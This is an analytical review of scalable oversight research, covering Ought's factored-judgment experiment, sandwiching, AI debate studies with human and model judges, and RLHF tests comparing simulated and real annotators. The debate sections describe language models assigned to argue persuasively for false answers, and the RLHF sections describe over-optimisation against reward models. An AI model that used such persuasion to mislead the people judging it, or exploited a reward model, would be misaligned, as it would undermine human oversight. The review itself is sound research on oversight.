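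Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide difficult reasoning among many people, ran a larger experiment with outside participants and published it on its own website (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Participants who hadn't read the review then each judged one step of the argument. Ought classified a claim as true only if every step passed.

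Ought collected 2,722 judgments on arguments about 49 claims. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the most detailed arguments, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69%. But Ought had already seen the data when it chose how to combine several people's estimates of the same step and how high the combined estimate had to be for the step to pass. Two other plausible pairs of choices gave 59% and 55%. The results varied this much because participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method brittle in its current form.

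One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear, but the second expert could reply only with short quotations, and none was enough to correct the impression. A scripted judge that made random errors couldn't have revealed this problem.

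A conference might well have rejected such an inconclusive result, but that is a guess. Evans, one of the researchers, announced the work on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked what had happened to it and what that implied for similar alignment methods. Ought later focused on Elicit, an AI research assistant.

### How a model took the judge's place

Sandwiching put AI systems back into these experiments and kept the human participants. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed it in a forum post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). In one of her examples, software engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who can't code then try to train one that is just as good. In another, people who speak only one language try to train a translation model as good as one trained by bilinguals.

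One of Cotra's rules of thumb for this plan was "If you're not dealing with humans, it probably doesn't count". She reasoned that if a model could become better than people at a task without any human feedback, success at that task was probably too clearly defined for it to be a good test of alignment.

Unlike Irving and Askell, Cotra expected most of the work to be software and machine-learning engineering, managing contractors, and common-sense problem-solving. She thought a good software engineer might retrain for it in six to twelve months. Her view seems right for collecting labels, which is routine work at AI companies, but less convincing for measuring how well people judge. Ought's results depended on how it combined people's estimates, and a trained experimenter would normally choose the method before collecting any data.

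Cotra also thought this kind of research could impress the wider machine-learning community more easily than theoretical alignment work. She evidently didn't expect involving people to count against it.

The first trial of sandwiching used real participants. Bowman and colleagues released it as a preprint in November 2022 and called it a simple proof of concept. By then, some researchers were already considering how to do without people, as in a July 2022 forum post titled "Artificial Sandwiching: When can we test scalable alignment protocols without humans?"

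Experiments with human debaters continued, such as the one by Michael and colleagues with New York University's debate team. But language models could now write passable arguments, and they began to replace both debaters and judges.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes experiments in which versions of Claude 2 played both the debaters and the judge. In an agenda drawn up with researchers at New York University, Anthropic had planned for the judge to generally be a person. The debaters could read a long passage and argued for rival answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments. The update lists experiments with people as a possible next step.

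The update gives no reason for starting with a model judge, but a possible reason is that training needed a numerical verdict on every debate. The system rewarded the winning argument and penalised the losing one according to how strongly the judge favoured one answer over the other. In some tests, a debater also wrote up to 16 versions of its argument and kept the one that the judge found most convincing. At 16 versions each, 500 test questions with two answers per question would give the judge 16,000 arguments to score. A person who took 50 seconds over each would need about 220 hours to test a single debater.

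Irving and Askell expected AI debaters to replace the human ones eventually, but they always meant the judge to be human because they wanted to study the judge. An experiment with a model judge can still show whether AI debaters learn to argue better, but it can't answer their question of whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

### What the big conferences ask of authors

The major machine-learning conferences neither require human studies nor officially discourage them. NeurIPS has had authors complete a checklist since 2021. In the 2025 version, authors who used crowdworkers or human subjects had to state whether the paper included participants' instructions and pay, and described any risks to them and any ethics approval. The checklist for the ACL conferences on language technology covers similar points, as well as recruitment, consent and annotators' demographics. ICML asks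 for a statement about a paper's wider impact, and Kharyal and colleagues used theirs to report their ethics approval. ICLR invites authors to add an ethics statement, which can cover human subjects.

These questions take little time to answer, so they probably don't deter many researchers. But they apply only to papers that involve people, so an author who used a model judge can mark them "not applicable". No item covers whether she should have tested her method on people. The closest is a NeurIPS question about whether a paper's main claims match its contributions and scope. A reviewer could use it to object when an author claims her method helps human overseers but has tested it only with model judges, though nothing in the checklist prompts reviewers to do so.

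Adding a human study during review is harder because authors usually have only a week or two to respond. Online recruitment can be fast enough, but a three-week wait for an ethics exemption would outlast the response period. Authors can often run more simulations in that time, so a considerate reviewer may ask for one even if she would rather see a human study. In its guidance, ACL also warns reviewers not to mark a paper down just because they can think of another experiment. This protects authors from unreasonable demands, but it could make reviewers hesitate to ask for a test on people.

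Comparison on shared benchmarks is probably a bigger obstacle. Reviewers expect a new method to outperform existing ones under the same conditions, which is much easier to arrange with a scripted teacher. For their main online experiments, Kharyal and colleagues compared five methods on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs of each:

$$5 \text{ methods} \times 6 \text{ tasks} \times 5 \text{ runs} = 150 \text{ training runs}$$

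The robot behaves differently in each run, so each run needs its own feedback. Real teachers would have had to give 150 separate rounds of feedback, plus 30 more for every extra method a reviewer asked for.

Their human study was far smaller. Eight participants rated recorded clips from one or both of two tasks, and the researchers compared their method with just one other, which also learned from ratings and could therefore use the same human data. Three of the methods in the larger comparison learned from choices between pairs of clips, so including them would have required a different kind of feedback. The design was a reasonable compromise, but it shows how much more data collection the usual standard of comparison can require when the feedback comes from people.

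### Credit for new methods

Researchers in explainable AI have made a similar complaint about their own field. In the ICML paper *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has wrongly developed methods before deciding what explanations are for and how to evaluate them. They recommend testing whether an explanation helps someone with a specific task, such as finding a fault in a model.

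One study used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% included a user study. Another 11% gave a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve.

The figure for user studies is only a rough guide. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and found three wrong. That 12% error rate is slightly higher than the share of papers with user studies, although the check covered all 20 questions, not just the one about user studies. The figure also includes many papers that study the inside of neural networks for scientific reasons. Moshkovitz and colleagues exclude these from their criticism because they don't claim to help users. The rate of user studies may therefore be higher among papers that do claim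 to help users.

In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, only four had evaluated them with a user study. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good. Even so, about three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately. The methods may well be useful, but users' impressions are weaker evidence than a test of whether people worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

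Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, long before there was much theory to explain it. They reply that deep learning researchers could clearly measure success by whether predictions were becoming more accurate, while explainability has no such measure.

Alignment falls in between. Its researchers have numbers to improve, such as the reward a robot earns or how often a judge prefers one chatbot to another, so they can rank methods and see steady progress. But if a simulated human produces those numbers, they can improve without any benefit to real people. Researchers could go a long time without noticing the problem, because their results would keep getting better.

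The 77% figure doesn't show that reviewers prefer new methods, because the sample contains no rejected papers. Researchers may submit more papers about methods. Official guidance is also less restrictive than the field's reputation suggests. NeurIPS has told reviewers that an original contribution doesn't have to be a new method, and ICLR has told them not to reject a paper just because it fails to beat the best existing results. However, the organisers probably wrote this guidance because some reviewers do judge papers in these ways.

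Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, though only "anecdotally", that machine-learning researchers may avoid user studies because these cost more and take longer. They also do not blame reviewers for the shortage of such studies.

### Conferences where user studies are normal

Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences such as CHI. HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction, has had a category for user studies. FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency, publishes legal and philosophical work alongside experiments, so papers there don't necessarily need participants.

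These differences don't prove that reviewers cause researchers to run human studies. Someone who has tested an interface on 100 people will naturally send the paper to CHI, and someone with a new training algorithm will choose ICML. Each might have done the same work even if only one conference existed.

But venues probably have some influence through what newcomers learn. A doctoral student who submits to CHI has to learn how to recruit participants and choose a sample size, because reviewers will ask about both. A student who submits only to machine-learning conferences can build a career without learning either. Irving and Askell described this skills gap, which would persist even if every NeurIPS reviewer welcomed human studies. No study seems to have tested whether the gap arises this way.

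Separate venues can also keep evidence from the developers who need it. If researchers publish a method at ICML and others publish a user study of it at CHI two years later, the method's developers may never see the results. Joint teams would reduce this risk. Irving and Askell recommend them, as do Moshkovitz and colleagues.

### Do reviewers turn human studies away?

There don't seem to be any published figures on whether a human study raises or lowers a paper's chance of acceptance, or on how often reviewers ask for one. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers could count the requests for human studies and compare acceptance rates for similar papers with and without them. Any difference might have another cause, since teams that can afford participants may also write stronger papers in other ways.

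Without such data, the best evidence comes from accepted papers. NeurIPS 2026 accepted a debate study by Carro and colleagues, whose extended version includes 507 human participants. ICML 2026 accepted the paper by Kharyal and colleagues, which had eight participants. In 2024, ICML gave one of its best-paper awards to a debate study by Khan and colleagues that used both human and model judges. NeurIPS also published the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which human feedback was central.

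These cases show that conferences don't reject all human studies. The two papers from 2026 also show that reviewers don't insist on one sample size. But the cases don't show that human studies have an equal chance of acceptance, because nobody knows how many similar papers the same conferences rejected.

Both of the 2026 papers also contain much simulation. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with people and more than 40 with language models, and analysed over 75,000 decisions by model judges. Kharyal and colleagues presented a new algorithm, mathematical proofs and simulated experiments on nine tasks before their human study. Perhaps a human study is easier to publish when it is added to a paper that already has what machine-learning reviewers expect. Or these researchers may simply have thought both kinds of evidence were useful. Kharyal and colleagues, at least, had their own reason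 to include people, since they call the shortage of human testing in their field "alarming".

Carro and colleagues also had the kind of expertise that Irving and Askell had asked for. Their team included a researcher from a neuroscience laboratory, and they based their group discussions on earlier psychological experiments about how crowds reach better judgments. They calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Most of them worked at universities and institutes in Argentina, and none worked at a major AI company. A team with the right expertise can therefore run a large human study and publish it at a leading conference without a major AI company's resources.

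If fear of reviewers were the main reason for using simulated humans, researchers should test on people more often when they publish without peer review, on their own websites, on forums or as preprints. Barnes and colleagues, Ought, and Bowman and colleagues all tested on people and released their results without waiting for a conference to accept them. They may have done so because conferences had little interest in such work, or because exploratory results were more useful to other researchers if they came out quickly.

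But company researchers have also used simulated humans in work that didn't go through peer review. Anthropic posted its debate update on a forum, where no reviewer could reject it for using people, and still postponed using human judges. The researchers may have picked up the habit at conferences earlier in their careers, but they are at least as likely to have chosen a model judge because they needed thousands of quick verdicts.

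## Do preference-learning methods perform the same with real people?

Researchers who tested the same preference-learning methods on simulated and real people have mostly found that simulation identifies the better method, but is less reliable at estimating how much it helps. In one experiment, simulated judges saw a clear improvement that human judges did not. In another, a method that helped simulated users showed no clear benefit for real ones.

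### Games and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play seven Atari games. In some runs, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips per game, and in others a scripted teacher compared clips using the game's true score. On most games, human labels worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted labels. The 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones, so a human label was roughly 60% as effective. The researchers suspected that human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace.

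Human labels sometimes trained the system better than scripted ones. In the racing game Enduro, a beginner rarely overtakes another car, so the true score provides little guidance. Contractors gave credit for getting closer to the car in front, and the system learned more from their labels than from the score. Human labels also worked better than scripted ones for a simulated four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

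*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared a crowd's labels with scripted ones on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. Agents trained on human labels performed better early in training, but those trained on scripted labels performed better by the end. One plausible reason is that people can see promise in a clumsy first attempt that earns almost no reward, but can't see the small differences between two good attempts that a formula can measure. Training only on clips that annotators agreed about made no meaningful difference, so their disagreement probably wasn't the main problem.

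Researchers have drawn different lessons from this paper. Muslimani and Taylor cite it as evidence that simulated and human feedback differ, and argue that tests on people are essential. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using scripted teachers to develop methods and to find out which parts of a method matter. Both positions can be right, because tests with scripted teachers can be good enough for choosing between two designs and still overstate how well the better one will do with people.

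Muslimani and Taylor's method worked well with human teachers. It first trains the reward model to give aimless movement the lowest possible reward. With scripted teachers, adding this step to existing algorithms significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 comparisons and never significantly harmed it. With human teachers, the method beat PEBBLE on both tasks, and it performed consistently across human and scripted teachers on one of them, swinging up a pole attached to a cart. But to save participants' time, the researchers had picked tasks that a robot could learn from fewer than 50 preference judgments. The gap between human and scripted teachers might be larger on harder tasks.

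### Ratings from eight people

R4, the rating-based method by Kharyal and colleagues, also did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones in a task called Reacher, where a jointed arm has to move its tip to a target and keep it there. Across both of the study's tasks, R4 clearly outperformed the rival rating-based method when people supplied the ratings.

This is impressive given how untidy the ratings were. Participants chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 grades, and often gave different grades to clips that had earned similar rewards. The paper's mathematics shows why this needn't matter much. R4 ranks clips by their predicted reward and penalises the squared difference between a clip's rank, R, and its rating, c. If the ratings a clip might receive have an average of μ, the expected penalty is:

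$$E[(R - c)^2] = (R - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

The last term is the spread of the ratings, which the reward model can't change. Training therefore moves each clip's rank towards its average rating. Individual mistakes do little harm as long as better clips still get higher ratings on average, but a bias that most raters share could put clips in the wrong order.

The instructions made a shared bias less likely. They told participants that slow, controlled movement was better than fast, unstable movement, and ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: staying near the target, reaching it several times, reaching it once and leaving, and never getting close. Participants could skip any clip they were unsure about. Since participants were applying something close to the script's own standard, it is not surprising that the robot learned much the same thing from their ratings as from the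 script's.

### Ten labels from people or a script

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called VOTP that needs only ten labelled pairs of clips. It uses a video model to match these pairs with thousands of unlabelled pairs and infers the missing labels from the matches. The researchers took human labels for the hopping and walking tasks from an earlier dataset and asked four people with no robotics background to label the robot-arm tasks. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones.

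| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Two-legged walker, learning from a beginner's runs | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Two-legged walker, learning partly from expert runs | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Arm opens a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Arm opens a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Arm slides a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Arm sweeps a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |

The walker accounts for the whole drop. On the other five tasks, human labels did marginally better on average. Luu and colleagues describe the walker's drop as slight, but at 17 points it is much larger than the variation between training runs. One possible reason is that the walker has to save energy as well as move forward, and energy use is harder to judge from a short clip than whether a door is open. But the hopper also has to save energy and people taught it well, so this can't be the full explanation.

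The table leaves out a second hopper dataset. Scripted labels didn't work on it for any of the methods compared, even in large quantities, so the researchers used human labels instead. With these, VOTP scored 91.1, slightly more than a robot trained on the true reward (87.5). A researcher with only a scripted teacher might have concluded that preference learning fails on this task.

### How people judge a clip

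A scripted teacher usually adds up the reward within each clip. People seem to care more about whether the robot is making good decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery game that helps to show this. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

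Suppose the destination is six moves away. In one clip, the vehicle drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a total reward of −1. In another, it drives three moves towards the destination and picks up no coins, for a total of −3. A teacher that adds up rewards chooses the first clip, but most people would probably prefer the second.

An alternative model assumes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much the vehicle's decisions have cost it. In a game without chance events, this is:

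$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (\text{reward in the clip} + V_{\text{end}})$$

V is the highest total the vehicle could still earn from a given position. At the start it is 50 − 6 = 44. The vehicle that drove towards the destination has three moves left, so it can finish with −3 + 47 = 44, and its regret is 0. The coin collector is nine moves from the destination and can finish with at most −1 + 41 = 40, so its regret is 4. Under the scripted-teacher formula with b = 1, a teacher that adds up rewards would choose the coin collector 88% of the time, while one that compares regret would choose the other vehicle 98% of the time.

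Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that regret described people's choices better than summed reward did, and that assuming that people choose by regret led to better-aligned reward functions. A scripted teacher can therefore be given the same goal as a person and still make different choices.

Algorithms that assume summed reward have still worked well with people, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) helps explain why. It examines what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by summed reward. Instead of a reward function, the algorithm learns roughly how far each move falls short of the best available one. A robot that treats this shortfall as a penalty will still tend to behave well, because the best move has none. Because the mistake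 is often harmless, good results with people don't show that the scripted teacher chooses as people do.

The distinction matters less for today's chatbots because developers mostly have people compare single replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the models of preference make much the same predictions when there is only one decision to judge. The distinction could matter more as developers train systems on long conversations or tasks with many steps.

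People's choices also depend on how researchers ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups of ten. One group learned to judge by summed reward, one learned to judge by regret, and one received no such training. Both kinds of training shifted choices towards the rule being taught. When another set of participants had to apply their training to a new game, only the summed-reward training had an effect, perhaps because learning about regret and then a new game was tiring. Rewording the question also changed choices, but only in some settings.

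In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences also depended on what they thought the system could do, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. For example, someone might prefer that a robot take a short route along a cliff edge if she thinks it has good balance, and a longer route if she doesn't. A simulation could therefore match people's choices under one set of instructions and fail under another.

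### A correct ranking of chatbot methods

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model, the prompt, the examples in it and the number of comparisons per request. The annotators' choices differed from one another, as people's do. When the annotators labelled training data, the researchers also reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate people's inconsistency, but they didn't do this when using the annotators to evaluate finished models.

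The researchers then compared two versions of the whole process, one in which simulated annotators provided the training labels and judged the results, and one in which people did both. The starting model had learned to imitate 10,000 example answers. Each model's score was how often judges preferred its answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Win rate, simulated labels and judges | Win rate, human labels and judges |
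|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by the reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration, which trains on such chosen answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 examples, no preference learning | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model, no preference learning | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME, which imitates the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

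The two rankings differ only in the order of the two models without preference learning. The usual measure of agreement between rankings is Spearman's correlation, where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.94$$

The paper's headline figure of 0.98 also covers models that the researchers had not trained, such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT. These extra models help check whether simulated judges rate answers as people do, but they provide no evidence about training on simulated labels. Some were also easy to rank. With human judges, GPT-4 won 70% of its comparisons, while the original model, before it had learned to follow instructions, won 7%.

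The 0.94 is therefore the better figure, but it is based on only six systems, four of which used preference learning. The researchers also left two other methods out of the human evaluation because those methods had done poorly during development. If the simulation had wrongly rejected a method that works well with people, this experiment would not have revealed it.

Simulated and human judges may also agree partly because both preferred longer answers. Preference learning made answers longer. Choosing the best of 16 answers, for instance, raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. Human judges even preferred the small PPO model to ChatGPT, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. A simulation that shares this bias can predict human ratings accurately even when those ratings are a poor measure of quality.

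### Simulated labels that did not help people

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge the best PPO model trained on labels from the 13 simulated annotators. It won 43% of its comparisons, compared with 44% for the starting model and 55% for the PPO model trained on human labels. Each figure has a standard error of less than two points, so the 12-point gap between the two PPO models is very unlikely to be chance, but the one-point difference from the starting model could easily be.

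The simulated judges scored the PPO model ten points above the starting model. AlpacaFarm correctly identified PPO as the best method, but people rated the PPO model it produced no better than one with no preference learning.

The random reversals probably explain part of this. Before them, the simulated annotators matched the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time. Reversing a quarter of their choices would lower this to:

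$$0.65 \times 0.75 + 0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.58$$

That isn't much better than tossing a coin. Human labels are inconsistent too, but the simulated training labels were more inconsistent by the paper's measure. Dubois and colleagues accept this for the sake of realism, since they intended the final training to use human labels.

### Why a judge that agrees with people can still mislead

As an alternative, the researchers tried a single GPT-4 prompt without the noise. It matched the human majority about 65% of the time. A fourth person matched that majority 66% of the time, so by this test GPT-4 was about as good an annotator as a person.

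GPT-4 nevertheless failed to reproduce over-optimisation, in which quality rises and then falls as researchers optimise harder against the reward model. This pattern occurred with human labels and judges, and with AlpacaFarm's 13 noisy simulated annotators. When GPT-4 provided the labels and judged the results, quality did not fall. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers also appeared to be much better than PPO, although people had preferred PPO. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would have optimised for too long and chosen the wrong method.

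GPT-4 disagreed with people about as often as they disagreed with one another, but its disagreements were much more predictable. It disagreed with the majority of its own repeated verdicts about 10% of the time, whereas a person disagreed with the majority of other people about 35% of the time. The agreement rate hid this difference because it doesn't show whether a judge's disagreements are random or consistent.

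Suppose GPT-4 labels the training pairs and chooses answers with bullet points more often than people would. It does so consistently, so the reward model learns this preference accurately. Training then produces more bullet points, and GPT-4 rates them favourably when it judges the results. People give conflicting labels, so a reward model learns their preferences less accurately. Optimising hard against that model then produces answers that it overrates, and human judges notice that they are worse.

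Dubois and colleagues hypothesise a version of this explanation. In support, they found that over-optimisation was strongest when they combined the 13 annotators with random reversals, and that it seemed to appear with the reversals alone.

GPT-4's consistency was an advantage for training a model that people would like. A PPO model trained on GPT-4's labels had a 50% win rate with human judges, seven points higher than the one trained on AlpacaFarm's realistic labels. A program that imitates people's inconsistency is therefore useful for predicting how a method will behave, but a more consistent program can produce better labels for training.

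On some tasks, model labels may be as good as human ones. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 summarisation study by Lee and colleagues (not the B-Pref team) in which training on an off-the-shelf language model's labels performed about as well as RLHF.

### Learning someone's writing style

In these experiments people only had to compare or rate what they saw. Gröner and Chiou studied a method that learns from how people rewrite text, which takes more effort. Users edited GPT-4o's summaries of short articles to suit an audience such as young children or busy managers.

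The study tested two ways of learning from users' edits to summaries, along with a baseline that learned nothing. One method showed GPT-4o the user's last five edits as examples, and the other kept a running list of preferences inferred from the edits. The main measure was how similar the edited summary was to the original, since a good summary should need few changes.

GPT-4o also played the user in the simulation. Both learning methods beat the baseline after one edit and then stopped improving, although the simulation continued for 20 articles. In the human experiment, each person edited ten summaries. Scores did not significantly improve between the first and last summaries for people using the baseline or the example-based method. They did improve for people using the list of preferences, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust this result because everyone in that group seemed to be simply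 cutting sentences, and some answers showed signs of fatigue. They conclude that neither learning method provided a benefit worth its extra computation.

The human evidence is weak because only 30 people remained after the heavy exclusions: 9 with the baseline, 13 with the examples and 8 with the list. With 13 people, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest one.

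Excluding people who left the first summary unchanged may also have distorted the results. An unchanged summary gets a perfect score, so removing these people lowered the average starting score and made later improvement more likely. This makes the increase in the list group even less convincing, but the lack of improvement in the other two groups slightly more convincing, since it appeared despite this advantage. Gröner and Chiou report that looser exclusions did not significantly change their conclusions.

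The edits provide better evidence that the simulated users were unrealistic. When editing for children, GPT-4o produced versions that averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o rewrote thoroughly and in a consistent style, which made its preferences easy to infer. People often just deleted sentences, which reveals little about the style they want. The model inferring these preferences was also GPT-4o, so it probably shared the simulated users' ideas about how to write for children.

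The similarity score is also hard to interpret, because a user may leave a summary unchanged either because she is satisfied or because she can't be bothered to edit it. In the human experiment, the score correlated only weakly (0.37) with people's own ratings of how suitable the summaries were. Simulated users don't get tired, so this ambiguity is easy to overlook until real people take part.

The simulation for DxHF, the interface that breaks chatbot answers into separate claims, predicted people's accuracy better, though not the extra time they needed. Its task was simpler than that of Gröner and Chiou's simulation, because it only had to represent how reliably someone chooses between two answers.

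### When do the two agree?

Simulated and human results were closest when researchers told people what to look for and a short clip showed whether the robot had done it. This is encouraging for tasks like opening a drawer, but the robotics comparisons took place under conditions that favour agreement. Researchers can only compare a scripted teacher with people on tasks with a known goal, and they usually explain that goal to the participants. The simulations made their most serious mistakes in AlpacaFarm and the writing experiment, where no true score existed.

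Results from scripts and real people are also more likely to agree when the question is which method works best. If people are harder to learn from than a script, every method may perform somewhat worse while the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some methods depend more than others on the judge's habits. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked better than PPO only when the judge was unusually consistent, and learning from edits clearly worked only when the user rewrote the text thoroughly.

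Researchers can check for some of these problems before relying on a simulated annotator. They could have several people and the simulated annotator judge the same 300 pairs of answers, then repeat the task a week later. This would show how often the simulated annotator agrees with people and whether it is as inconsistent as they are. With two people, the test would require 1,200 human judgments, which would cost about $360 at AlpacaFarm's rates. If a method depends on people's effort, researchers would need to watch at least a few people use it.

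## Do oversight methods help human judges as they help model judges?

In most experiments since 2023, people judged answers more accurately after reading a debate. Debate has also helped model judges, mainly when they didn't already know the answer. Differences in what each group knew at the start explain much of why debate seemed to help people but not weaker models in the newest comparison. Researchers know far less about how people would cope with AI systems trained to win debates, because the teams that train such systems have used model judges.

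### Debates about a hidden story

An oversight experiment needs questions that the judge can't answer alone but the researchers can. Most early debate studies took these questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In the usual setup, which Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The debaters can support their claims with certified quotations from the story.

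Parrish and colleagues published two studies of short debates in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges were not significantly more accurate after one or two rounds of arguments. A year later, Michael and colleagues tried longer debates between skilled human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy with a single expert. Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 played the debaters.

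In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate and showed the debates to human and model judges. Human accuracy rose from 60% without arguments to 88% with a debate, and model accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Both gained 28 percentage points, the closest match between people and models in this literature.

The match between human and model judges may depend on the story being hidden from both. Neither could know what happened in it, so both had a lot to learn from the quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. That would fit Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results, in which model judges mostly gained little from debate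 when nothing was hidden from them.

### People and models judge the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges without using a hidden text. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each question offered a true statement and a plausible false one. Judges picked one, rated their confidence, read a debate and picked again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

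One question concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded the flights weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent, writing at the same time and without having seen this point, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

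Of the 507 human participants, 92 took part in the main debate experiment. Before the debate, 38 of them (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. If debate had no effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would then be:

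$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{23}{0} + \binom{23}{1} + \binom{23}{2} + \binom{23}{3} + \binom{23}{4}}{2^{23}} \approx 0.003$$

Carro and colleagues report p = .028 after correcting for the many other tests they ran, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. However, 57.6% is still a low score. If 92 people had guessed at random, their score would be at least this far from 50% about one time in six.

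Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, who argued for an assigned answer. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale. Confidence rose by only 10 points after debate, although those judges had better reason to become more confident. The change in accuracy was 19 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference of about 2.1 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that debate was better.

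But the debate group had started ten points lower. If its members' first guesses were unlucky, some of the improvement could be their luck evening out. Two other groups help to check this because they read debates in the same way before discussing them. Across all three groups, 48.5% of the 324 people were right before the debate and 58.6% were right afterwards. This improvement of about ten points is a better estimate than the headline sixteen, and the final score is clearly better than guessing.

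Discussing the debate with other participants did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it. Simple voting did better. When the researchers sorted individual judges into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised post-debate accuracy to 65.3%.

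### Did the models face the same task?

Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, but the facts were probably in the language models' training data. GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before debate and 90.4% afterwards, the only significant improvement among five large commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068).

A judge who starts at 85% has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. The change in accuracy depends on the starting accuracy, a, the share of wrong answers the judge corrects, c, and the share of right answers the judge abandons, l:

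$$\text{change} = (1 - a)\,c - a\,l$$

The paper's figures are enough to calculate c and l for each judge. Each model saw nearly all the debates twice, with the order of the arguments swapped.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
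| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Together, the five models corrected 42 of their 115 wrong answers, or 37%, about the same share as people did. They abandoned only 5% of their right answers, compared with 16% for people. By this measure, the large models used debates at least as well as people did. Their overall accuracy barely changed because they had so few wrong answers to correct.

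If people had started at 85% and switched at the same rates as before, they would have lost accuracy:

$$0.15 \times 0.35 - 0.85 \times 0.16 \approx -0.08$$

That is a slightly larger drop than Claude Sonnet 4's. The calculation underestimates well-informed people, who would probably be harder to talk out of a right answer. But it shows that a rise in one group and a fall in another can't establish which group judges debates better.

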